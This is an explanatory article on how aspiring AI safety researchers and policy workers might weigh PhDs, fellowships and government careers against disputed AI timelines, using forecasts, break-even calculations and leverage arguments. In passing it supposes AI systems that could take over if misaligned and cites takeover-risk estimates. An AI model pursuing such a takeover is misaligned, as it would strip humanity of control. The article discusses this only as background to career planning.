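# Career and training choices in AI safety when AI timelines are disputed

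## The choice, and what forecasters disagree about

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale, including people permanently losing control of those systems. Technical researchers study how AI models behave and how to train them to behave as intended. Policy specialists, mostly in governments and think tanks, work on laws, standards and international agreements. People who want to join either group have to decide how long to train before they start. In most professions, young people do well to build skills and credentials early and use them for the next forty years. That advice assumes the later years will matter. Many people in AI safety doubt this because they expect AI to transform the world within a few years, while other forecasters think that change is decades away.

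An undergraduate finishing a computer science degree wants to do technical safety research. A PhD would take her 3 to 7 years, so if she started in autumn 2027 she would finish between 2030 and 2034. A mid-career software engineer has less need of a credential and more salary to lose. He could spend a few months on a fellowship, where newcomers carry out a project under a mentor, and be applying for safety jobs before the end of 2027. A junior civil servant who stays in the civil service and is promoted at the usual speed will reach a senior post in about ten years, around 2036. She could also leave for a think tank next spring. A five-year disagreement about AI timelines barely affects the engineer's plan, which takes months, but could ruin the civil servant's plan to reach a senior post, which takes a decade.

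All of them need a view on AI timelines. An AI timeline is a forecast, best given as a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. People most often mean transformative AI, which is AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over if misaligned (pursuing goals other than those its developers meant to give it). Automated AI research is a narrower milestone, at which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI, with little or no human work. Many forecasters expect transformative AI to follow quickly from it, since each generation of AI could then build the next. The arrival date is the date after which a person's work can no longer change the outcome much, and people dispute which AI milestone marks it.

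Direct work is work meant to reduce AI risk now, as opposed to training for such work. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person achieve more later. A long investment is a path whose benefits come mainly after several years, like the undergraduate's PhD or the civil servant's climb. Its value depends partly on the training multiplier, which is the ratio of what a person achieves per year after the training to what they would achieve without it. A multiplier of 1.4 means 40% more. The value also depends on leverage, which is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if AI arrives at a given date. One source of leverage is neglectedness, or how few people and resources already go to a problem. A person who cannot settle on a date may adopt a staged plan, with a set point at which they review the evidence and continue or switch.

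### The spread of forecasts

Published forecasts run from next year to the end of the century. The nearest come from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its staff forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts when AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), and published its figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The website Metaculus pools volunteers' predictions. The philosopher Toby Ord set out his own probability distribution earlier in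 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 published AI researchers in December 2024, and the Hungarian press article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the results.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
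| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord (Forethought) | 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
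| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Every occupation open to automation | 50% by 2098 |

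Some of this spread comes from the questions asked. In the AI Impacts survey, the same population's date for machines doing every task was 2042, while its date for automating every occupation was 2098. The two events sound nearly alike, but the dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Someone who heard only one of the two dates would badly misunderstand what AI researchers think.

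The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date needs the same care. The panel's median member gave AI an 80% chance of passing the bar before 2100, and 2050 is the midpoint only if it does. Taken at face value, that is roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The bar is also high, because AI must outdo a very good professional in every desk occupation. The date therefore depends on whichever occupation takes AI longest, and a great deal could have changed by then.

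Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures staff give about even odds that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their bar is in most respects at least as demanding as the panel's, so the two groups also disagree widely about what will happen.

Past accuracy helps somewhat in judging between them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results are a reason to discount the panel's late dates, but not a strong one, because a forecaster can be right about the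 next 18 months of AI capabilities and wrong about when those capabilities will transform the economy.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures dates in the table are new. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Kokotajlo then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, every member of the group expected it in 2027.

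Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though people still direct that research. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress had only roughly doubled, so such self-reports are not a reliable measure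 of output.

METR's researchers saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, but they were not confident of this. Their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more data, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Simple extrapolations of recent trends in research skill, self-reported productivity and Anthropic's own automation figures put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched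 the new speed-up, the median was February 2027. They say they published in haste, and they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

Other forecasters also revised their estimates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

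These forecasts are not all independent evidence, because much of the November shift goes back to one study of one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the inference. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even within this small community, most people still thought the extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

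The more substantial objection is that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer can mark the answer right or wrong. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is much messier, and he points to data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the short-timeline forecasts imply.

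OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has evidence for both sides. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The completion rates are low for agents that are supposed to replace the whole research staff within a year or so, but they are rising fast. Whether 2027 is a sensible date depends a good deal on whether agents improve as quickly on the remaining tasks, and nobody has the data to settle that.

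The AI Futures dates and Christiano's odds assume that no one deliberately slows AI development, but many people in AI policy are working to slow it. Christiano argued in his recent lectures for slowing down immediately (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If governments or companies did so, advanced AI would arrive later, and skills that take years to acquire would be worth more.

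### Why a median is a poor planning date

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among the informed with a broad distribution over possible years, rather than adopting the year given by the forecaster they find most credible, as many do. Someone with a narrow distribution would need great confidence that they see more clearly than their peers, who by definition see more clearly about half the time. Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are already broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (now at METR) and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped a great deal.

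Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a forecast that covers a wide range of dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Ord reports, which predates the November revision, the most likely single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. A long tail of later dates pushed the median to 2030. There was a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and another 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away. By American presidential term, the chances were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

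If the undergraduate had treated the median of 2030 as a deadline, she would have turned down a five-year PhD starting in 2027 because it would end two years too late. Yet the same distribution gave a 37% chance that such AI would still not exist when the next presidential term ended in January 2033, which is too large a chance to ignore. That does not show that the PhD is a good idea, since a graduate needs time after the degree to benefit from it. A civil servant would make the opposite mistake by planning as if such AI could not arrive in the current term, when the chance was 28%.

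Ord warns against two habits he sees in government, and individuals have them too. One is to hear that experts are uncertain and then pick whichever credible date suits. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably will not happen until the events arrive.

His argument relies on treating the disputing experts as peers, and Todd's scoring gives some reason not to. It still holds under the November forecasts, though the early end of the distribution moves earlier. Ord's interval leaves about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, while the middle of the AI Futures range is 50% before 2028. The two forecasts cover slightly different events, but someone who gives half their confidence to each should expect roughly a 30% chance or more of arrival by 2029, and still about a 25% chance or more of arrival after 2038. Both chances are large enough to plan for. In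 another issue of his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that even a well-calibrated forecaster will see the event come later than their current median half the time, and later than the earliest median they ever published most of the time. A person who changes course at each alarming update, and never back, will end up planning for a date that is too early.

### Which event matters to a career

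How useful a probability distribution over dates is depends on which event it dates. Mowshowitz's list of possible events in *Quickly, There’s No Time* includes AI with a given capability, AI having some effect in the physical world, people dropping out of AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change what happens, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be years apart.

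For planning, Ord uses the point at which AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over if misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He argues that plans should pay off before then, because anything that pays off later will probably be severely disrupted. This threshold is more useful to the undergraduate than a date for passing some set of tests, but it means that his median of 2038 can't be compared directly with a forecast for an automated researcher. He also thinks that people underrate slow projects, since even a book, which needs about five years to have an effect, loses only around a fifth of its expected value to the chance that it comes too late.

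In June 2026 the newsletter Multiplier proposed that someone choosing a career should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of those decisions probably lie in the past, others will cluster around the first really dangerous systems, and decisions about how to use AI's powers will follow if humanity gets through that period. The timing of important decisions can differ widely from a capability forecast. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's views imply something like a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, yet he was willing to place 60% of the importance of decisions after 2032.

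The proposal then adjusts for leverage, which is higher if AI comes soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and those who have can aim better because they know which companies, governments and techniques are involved. The adjustment multiplies each period's importance by its leverage and scales the products to add up to 100%. Multiplier calls the result Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage.

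| Period | Share of decision importance (Greenblatt) | Assumed leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Multiplier's test case is a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, with a training multiplier of 1.4 and a benefit that lasts until the end of 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4. With Greenblatt's shares and no adjustment for leverage, the degree is slightly ahead. Going straight into a job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while the degree scores nothing before 2029 and then 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the shares adjusted for leverage, the job is well ahead, at 87 to about 60.

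The threefold leverage figure tips the comparison towards starting now, but Multiplier says the figure may be completely wrong. It comes from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a somewhat different question. However, the degree was only slightly ahead before the leverage adjustment, so a much smaller figure would also favour starting now. The two options tie if work before 2029 has 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, and any higher figure favours starting now. They also tie, with no leverage adjustment, if the share of important decisions that fall before 2029 rises from 15% to 18% and the share after 2036 drops by the same amount. The forecasts of November 2026 would raise the pre-2029 share by more than that.

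One assumption, however, favors the job. The example has a newcomer achieving as much in the first year of an entry-level policy job as in the eighth, but most newcomers achieve less in their first year. If the first two years of work count for half as much as later ones, leverage before 2029 has to reach 2.4 for the job to match the degree.

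## How to compare career plans across arrival dates

Multiplier's master's degree was the better choice under one way of counting the years and the worse choice under another. A PhD or working up to a senior government role puts more years at risk, so anyone considering either needs a way to compare plans that produce benefits at different times, when AI may arrive before some of them produce any.

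### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the research fellowship MATS, wrote down such a method in about 2023. He had seen many newcomers to AI safety conclude that AI would arrive soon, drop everything and start on research that might pay off quickly. He suspected that a lot of them lacked the skills to achieve much in so short a time. Instead of telling people what to do, he sometimes gives them the exercise in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people do, and "argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option with the highest value. The exercise has four steps:

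1. Write down your credence (how likely you think it is) that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. For each date, write down the plan you would follow if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by your credence in its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

One reader objected that these dates didn't help someone who expected AGI within five years, and Kidd replied that people should feel free to choose their own. Because 2027 is now so close, 2028 is a better choice for the earliest date, which puts the three arrival dates about 2, 6 and 16 years away.

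Each plan needs a score at every arrival date, but the last step, taken literally, scores each plan only at its own date. Suppose the undergraduate from the earlier example counts a year of the work she could do straight after graduating as 1 unit, and gives the three dates credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Her plan for the early date is to start work now. Her plan for the late date is a five-year PhD, with 0.3 units a year while she studies and 1.5 a year afterwards. Scored only at their own dates, starting now gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the PhD gets 0.3 × (1.5 + 16.5) = 5.4. But if she starts work now and AI doesn't arrive in two years, she will carry on working. Counted over all three dates, starting now scores 7.8 and the PhD 6.8, so the ranking reverses.

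Kidd also warns people not to adjust their credences to justify the plan they already prefer. This is easy to do without noticing, because a small change can decide a close choice. If the PhD gave the undergraduate 1.7 units a year instead of 1.5, starting now would still be slightly ahead, but moving 5 percentage points of credence from the early date to the late one would produce a tie. People can't tell a 30% chance from a 25% chance by introspection. Writing down the credences before calculating any scores helps somewhat.

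He encourages honest revision, as long as it isn't predictable. If the undergraduate expects her next update to bring the date closer, she should bring it closer now. One reader thought most people had failed to do this, since timelines in the field kept getting shorter, and suggested that planners allow for further shortening.

The tilde in Kidd's title means "roughly", and he gives several reasons for not applying the rule too strictly. A person who dislikes the thought of achieving nothing if AI comes early may prefer a plan that would achieve something at every arrival date, even if it achieves less on average. Two plans may begin with the same step, which makes the immediate decision easier. Another consideration is what would happen to the field if everyone used the exercise. The reader who expected timelines to shorten worried that too many people would choose PhDs and that less safety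 research would come out in the meantime, though PhD students' papers might draw more academics into the field.

### What a plan teaches, and what comes after it

Kidd's exercise treats a plan as a one-time choice, and some of the replies tried to correct this. One pointed out that the plan a person follows affects how accurate their estimates will be when they reassess. Someone certain of a date has no use for evidence about dates, so a plan written as if the date were certain won't include gathering any. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but this does little good if the plan produces no new information.

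The most useful information is often about the person. One piece of advice in the replies was for people who have never tried research to do an internship or publish something before committing to graduate school, since a PhD can be lonely and unproductive for many. Such a trial can help a lot even when time is short. Suppose the undergraduate thinks a five-year PhD is equally likely to triple her yearly output or to raise it by only 20%, and that she would produce nothing useful while studying. With the same credences as before, going straight into the PhD and going straight to work each average about 7.8 units. If she first spends six months on a trial project that reliably shows which case she is in, and then chooses, her average rises to 8.7, even if the project achieves nothing. A less reliable trial would raise it by less.

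Another suggestion was to compare sequences of plans, such as following one plan until 2027 and switching to another if AGI has not arrived by then. Starting work now does not rule out a PhD in 2029, so the fair comparison is between a PhD now and a job now with the option of a PhD later. That option is worth less to people who would find it hard to return to study, for instance because they depend on a salary by then.

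Rules of thumb for how long to explore are of limited help because the result depends on what counts as exploration. One of Kidd's readers expected dangerous AI in about 15 years and borrowed a rule from the mathematics of search, which is to spend the first 37% of the available time exploring without committing. That came to five or six years. Counting an earlier software engineering job as exploration left about three years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one.

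### The break-even multiplier

A simple formula covers the choice between training and starting now. Direct work yields 1 unit a year until AI arrives, T years from today. Training lasts L years and yields r units a year meanwhile, then m units a year until AI arrives, where m is the training multiplier. Training does better if

r · E[min(T, L)] + m · E[max(T − L, 0)] > E[T]

E[ ] stands for the average over the possible arrival dates, each weighted by its credence. The smaller of T and L, written min(T, L), is the time the person spends in training before she finishes or AI arrives. The other term, max(T − L, 0), is the time she then has to use the training, which is zero if AI arrives first. These two periods always add up to T, so the condition has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

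(m − 1) · E[max(T − L, 0)] > (1 − r) · E[min(T, L)]

The right-hand side is the work she gives up while training, and the left-hand side is the extra work she does afterwards.

In this illustration, T is 2, 6 or 16 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This is close to the view of someone who splits their confidence equally between Ord and the AI Futures Project. Someone who starts work now gets an average of 7.8 working years. If she does a five-year PhD first, she averages 4.1 years of study and 3.7 years of work. If she achieves nothing useful while studying, the PhD has to multiply her later output by 7.8 / 3.7, or about 2.1, to match starting now. If she works at 0.3 of the normal rate during the degree, the multiplier drops to 1.8. In an ordinary forty-year career with no deadline, a multiplier of 1.14 would be enough, even if she achieved nothing useful while studying.

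With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are nearer to the AI Futures forecasts of November, the average falls to 4.6 years, and only 1.4 of them come after the degree. The break-even multiplier rises to 3.3, or 2.6 with some useful work during the PhD. The same calculation for other lengths of training gives these break-even multipliers:

| Years of training | Credences 0.3, 0.4, 0.3; r = 0 | Credences 0.3, 0.4, 0.3; r = 0.3 | Credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1; r = 0 | Credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1; r = 0.3 |
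|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

Training length matters about as much as the forecast. A three-year PhD needs the same multiplier under the early-leaning credences as a five-year PhD does under the milder ones. The engineer's fellowship lasts only a few months, so it needs to improve his work only very slightly to be worthwhile.

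The formula also shows that planning on the median arrival date alone can be misleading. In the base example, the median is 6 years away, which leaves one year of work after a five-year PhD. By that measure, the PhD would need a multiplier of 6 to break even, nearly three times the true figure. The true figure is lower because AI may arrive late. If AI arrives before the end of the PhD, the student loses at most five years of work, but if it arrives late, she can benefit for a decade or more.

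The result depends heavily on the late scenario. The 30% chance that AI takes 16 years contributes 3.3 of the 3.7 expected years after the degree. In the eleven years after graduation in that scenario, colleagues without a PhD may learn much of the same on the job, and few qualifications keep their whole advantage for that long. The break-even multiplier of 2.1 is therefore probably too low. If the degree's advantage lasts only five years after graduation, the multiplier rises to 3.2.

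The multiplier also varies from person to person, because it is a ratio that is large for someone who could do little without training and close to 1 for someone who already has the skills. One of Kidd's readers thought people overestimate how long they need before they can contribute. A few newcomers had done useful research within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. A student with that background should assume a lower multiplier than one with no relevant background.

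How much the dates matter depends on a person's multiplier. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) takes the position in its title, and critics replied that different timelines can change the value of a PhD considerably. In the example, Lawsen is right about anyone whose multiplier is below 2.1 or above 3.3, because they would make the same choice under both sets of credences. People with multipliers between those values would choose differently depending on which set they used.

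### Projects that pay off all at once

A PhD benefits the student year by year, so most of its value depends on having many years after graduation. Some other slow projects deliver most of their value at one point, so the chance of being too late reduces their value less. One example is the five-year book in Ord's Forethought essay. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

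The discount follows from the forecast. A book that takes five years to write keeps 70% of its value under the base credences and 40% under the early-leaning ones. A five-year PhD leaves 3.7 of 7.8 working years under the base credences, or 47%, so the book's discount doesn't apply to the PhD.

Ord also makes a broader guess about options that take 5 to 10 years to produce results. If one of these looks best to someone before they consider AI timelines, he thinks it will still be best about half the time once they do. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which is enough to exceed a break-even multiplier of 2.1 and often one of 3.3. He also counts neglectedness against slow projects. In his view, the extra value of working now, while few others do, is sometimes a bigger consideration than the risk of finishing too late.

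Ord has no data on how often people have options that good, and his own examples are successes. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact his own giving would have had. He was also unsure whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people have since told him that the book led them to work on those threats. A fair estimate of what slow projects are worth would also have to include the organisations that never grew and the books that nobody read.

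### Ability rises while leverage falls

So far every year of work before arrival has counted equally. Benjamin Todd thinks the value of a year changes over time, through two effects that partly cancel out. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, he says that people become more able to help as they gain experience. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might have 10 or even 100 times the ability of a new graduate. He also says that a given amount of work on AI achieves less as more people take the problem seriously.

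Todd applies this to three scenarios. In the first, AI companies are right that they will automate AI research within a couple of years. In the second, they are somewhat too optimistic, and it happens in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stall, perhaps for decades. As a compromise, Todd plans for a scenario somewhat later than the earliest one. Some people argue for acting as if the earliest scenario were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would count for most, but a student who has just started college might not have graduated by then. Todd says the best year for a person's impact is where the rising curve of their ability crosses the falling curve of leverage.

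Rising ability does trade off against falling leverage. A person's yearly achievement is ability multiplied by leverage, so for small changes, the percentage change in achievement is the sum of the percentage changes in ability and leverage. Achievement therefore keeps growing as long as ability gains more in percentage terms than leverage loses. It peaks when the two rates are equal, so the crossing point does not identify the peak.

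Suppose a person's ability grows at 50% a year at first, and this rate drops by 5 percentage points every year, while leverage falls at a steady 20% a year (all compounded continuously). The two rates match after 6 years, so ability multiplied by leverage peaks then. The year in which the ability and leverage curves cross depends on the scale used for each. If ability starts at 1 and leverage at 10, they cross just before year 4. If leverage starts at 100 instead, they cross between years 10 and 11. The person's situation is the same in both cases, because neither quantity has a natural unit.

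The risk that AI arrives first makes the best year earlier. A 5% chance of arrival each year, which is close to Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years, moves the best year from year 6 to year 5. A 15% chance each year moves it to year 3.

This rule supports Todd's advice that younger people should mostly plan for medium-term scenarios, while established people can concentrate on short ones. A senior researcher whose ability grows by 5% a year is already at the peak if leverage falls faster than that. However, the undergraduate needs more than her peak year to decide what to do until then, because the years before year 6 also count and her ability would also grow if she went straight to work. To choose between the two routes, she has to add up her impact over all the years of each.

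### How fast leverage might fall

The AI safety field's growth rate gives a rough estimate of how fast a researcher's leverage falls. One reader told Kidd that being one researcher out of 300 seems more useful than being one out of 1,500. A common assumption about diminishing returns is that every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, so one extra researcher contributes half as much when the field is twice as large. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the AI safety field, at 10–25% a year. If AI safety grew at that pace, an extra researcher's contribution would fall by about 9–20% a year.

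Such a fall makes long training much harder to justify. With the base credences and no useful work during a five-year PhD, the break-even multiplier rises from 2.1 to 3.4 if the value of a year's work drops by 10% annually, and to 6.0 if it drops by 20%. With some useful work during the degree, the multipliers at those two rates are 2.7 and 4.5. The rate of decline matters more than any other assumption in the example, and nobody has measured it directly.

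Suppose the civil servant's climb takes ten years and she does half as much good on the way up as she would at a think tank. If leverage doesn't fall, she needs a multiplier of 2.7 at the top, well below Todd's figure of 10. If leverage falls by 10% a year, she needs 5.5. At 20% a year she needs 15, so a tenfold gain in ability would no longer be enough. This calculation treats promotion as a single jump in year ten, which slightly understates the value of government careers because a civil servant gains influence along the way.

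### Whether early work is worth more

Forethought doubts that short timelines have more leverage overall. Taylor and MacAskill divide the ways a person can help into two. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for instance by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, and its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. People who argue for early work usually consider how much they can reduce the risk but forget that how good the future would be without a takeover also depends on when AI arrives.

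The two authors estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, which is a demanding standard, if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and keeping those values from going wrong later.

| Automated AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
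|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Their absolute figures differ by a factor of about three to five, but in both, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. The higher risk of a coup under very fast progress counts against 2027, and the growing chance that an authoritarian China leads counts against 2045. The gap between 2035 and 2045 is less certain, because Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.

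The authors describe many of these inputs as guesses they cannot fully explain. They had expected late arrival to rank highest, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked early arrival first. The 30–50% figure is therefore weak evidence about the future, but the reminder to count the value of what one saves is sound.

By this estimate, someone whose work would cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point with arrival in 2035 should aim at 2027 only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points with arrival then, leaving aside how likely each date is. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet that threshold, because there would be too little time to train others. Funders probably do not, since new projects need years before they can use large sums well, so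 Taylor and MacAskill suggest that funders focus on 2035. They tentatively suggest that people who want to improve a future without a takeover plan for 2045. The advice for the first two groups does not apply to the undergraduate, because she is neither experienced nor rich.

The estimate can change the result of Multiplier's comparison between a job and a master's degree, which assumed that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If that ratio ignores the value of the future, the correction lowers it to between 2 and 2.3. The job still beats the degree if every year of work counts equally, because it then needs a ratio of only 1.2. But if a newcomer's first two years count for half, the job needs a ratio of 2.4, and the degree comes out slightly ahead.

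### Which dates to aim at

The AI governance researcher Oscar Delaney collected the arguments on both sides in *What timelines to act on*, in spring 2026. He gives the same two reasons as Multiplier for planning around early dates, that the work is more neglected and easier to target. Ord writes that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different core technology and high unemployment caused by AI. Switching from a plan for early arrival to one for late arrival is also easier than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to change course. Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a movement, which needs years of growth and can't be rushed at the end.

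Other arguments on his list favour planning for later dates. Many people in AI safety are junior and will have much more influence in ten years. Some goals, such as certain international agreements, may need many steps in sequence. People who think the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to them about AI regulation may do better to prepare for a later administration.

Two people with the same forecast of when AI will arrive can reasonably plan for different dates if they disagree about how dangerous it is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrivals, and should work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see early arrivals as nearly hopeless, and should work on later ones, where humanity has a real chance of avoiding it.

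Delaney finds the arguments for early dates slightly stronger and suggests planning around the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. For Ord, that is roughly 2033. For the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it was early 2029 according to his March estimates. A five-year PhD starting in autumn 2027 would end a year before Ord's date and more than three years after Greenblatt's. Delaney admits that using a single date is a crude substitute for weighing all the possible dates. He also thinks people should specialise even if they all agree on the forecast, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates.

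In reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt argues that most people, or at least most of the talent in the field, should still focus on short timelines. He accepts many of Ord's points, including the need to plan across a wide range of dates. But he thinks early arrival is riskier as well as more neglected, and that most work does more good where the risk is higher. He also thinks people reason more clearly about problems that are close and concrete, and he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

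His forecast alone does not rule out training. At the time, he gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Suppose the early arrivals fall at the middle of each period, and a five-year PhD allows no useful work until it ends. To break even, the PhD must make each later year of work 2.5 times as valuable if arrivals after the five years average 10 years away, or about 1.8 times if they average 15. His conclusion depends more on leverage, the part of his argument with the least evidence.

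The claim that short-timeline work rarely does harm later was also disputed. One commenter pointed to AI companies, which have justified racing to the frontier by saying that powerful AI is coming soon and that they should be there to make it safe. If that race makes AI arrive sooner, a plan made for early arrival has helped cause that. Greenblatt takes a different objection more seriously, that a large share of effort should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He disagrees with both parts but says he is very uncertain.

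Training that takes a long time differs from research aimed at a distant AGI. Trevor Levin notes in *Timelines to what?* (2026), the essay with the master's degree example, that such research requires guessing what the AGI will look like and how people will build it. A degree in public policy does not depend on those guesses and stays useful if AI arrives later than expected. A student can also follow Greenblatt's advice during a PhD by choosing research that would matter within two years, which raises r. In the base example, raising r from 0 to 0.3 lowers the break-even multiplier from 2.1 to 1.8.

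## Whether to do a PhD

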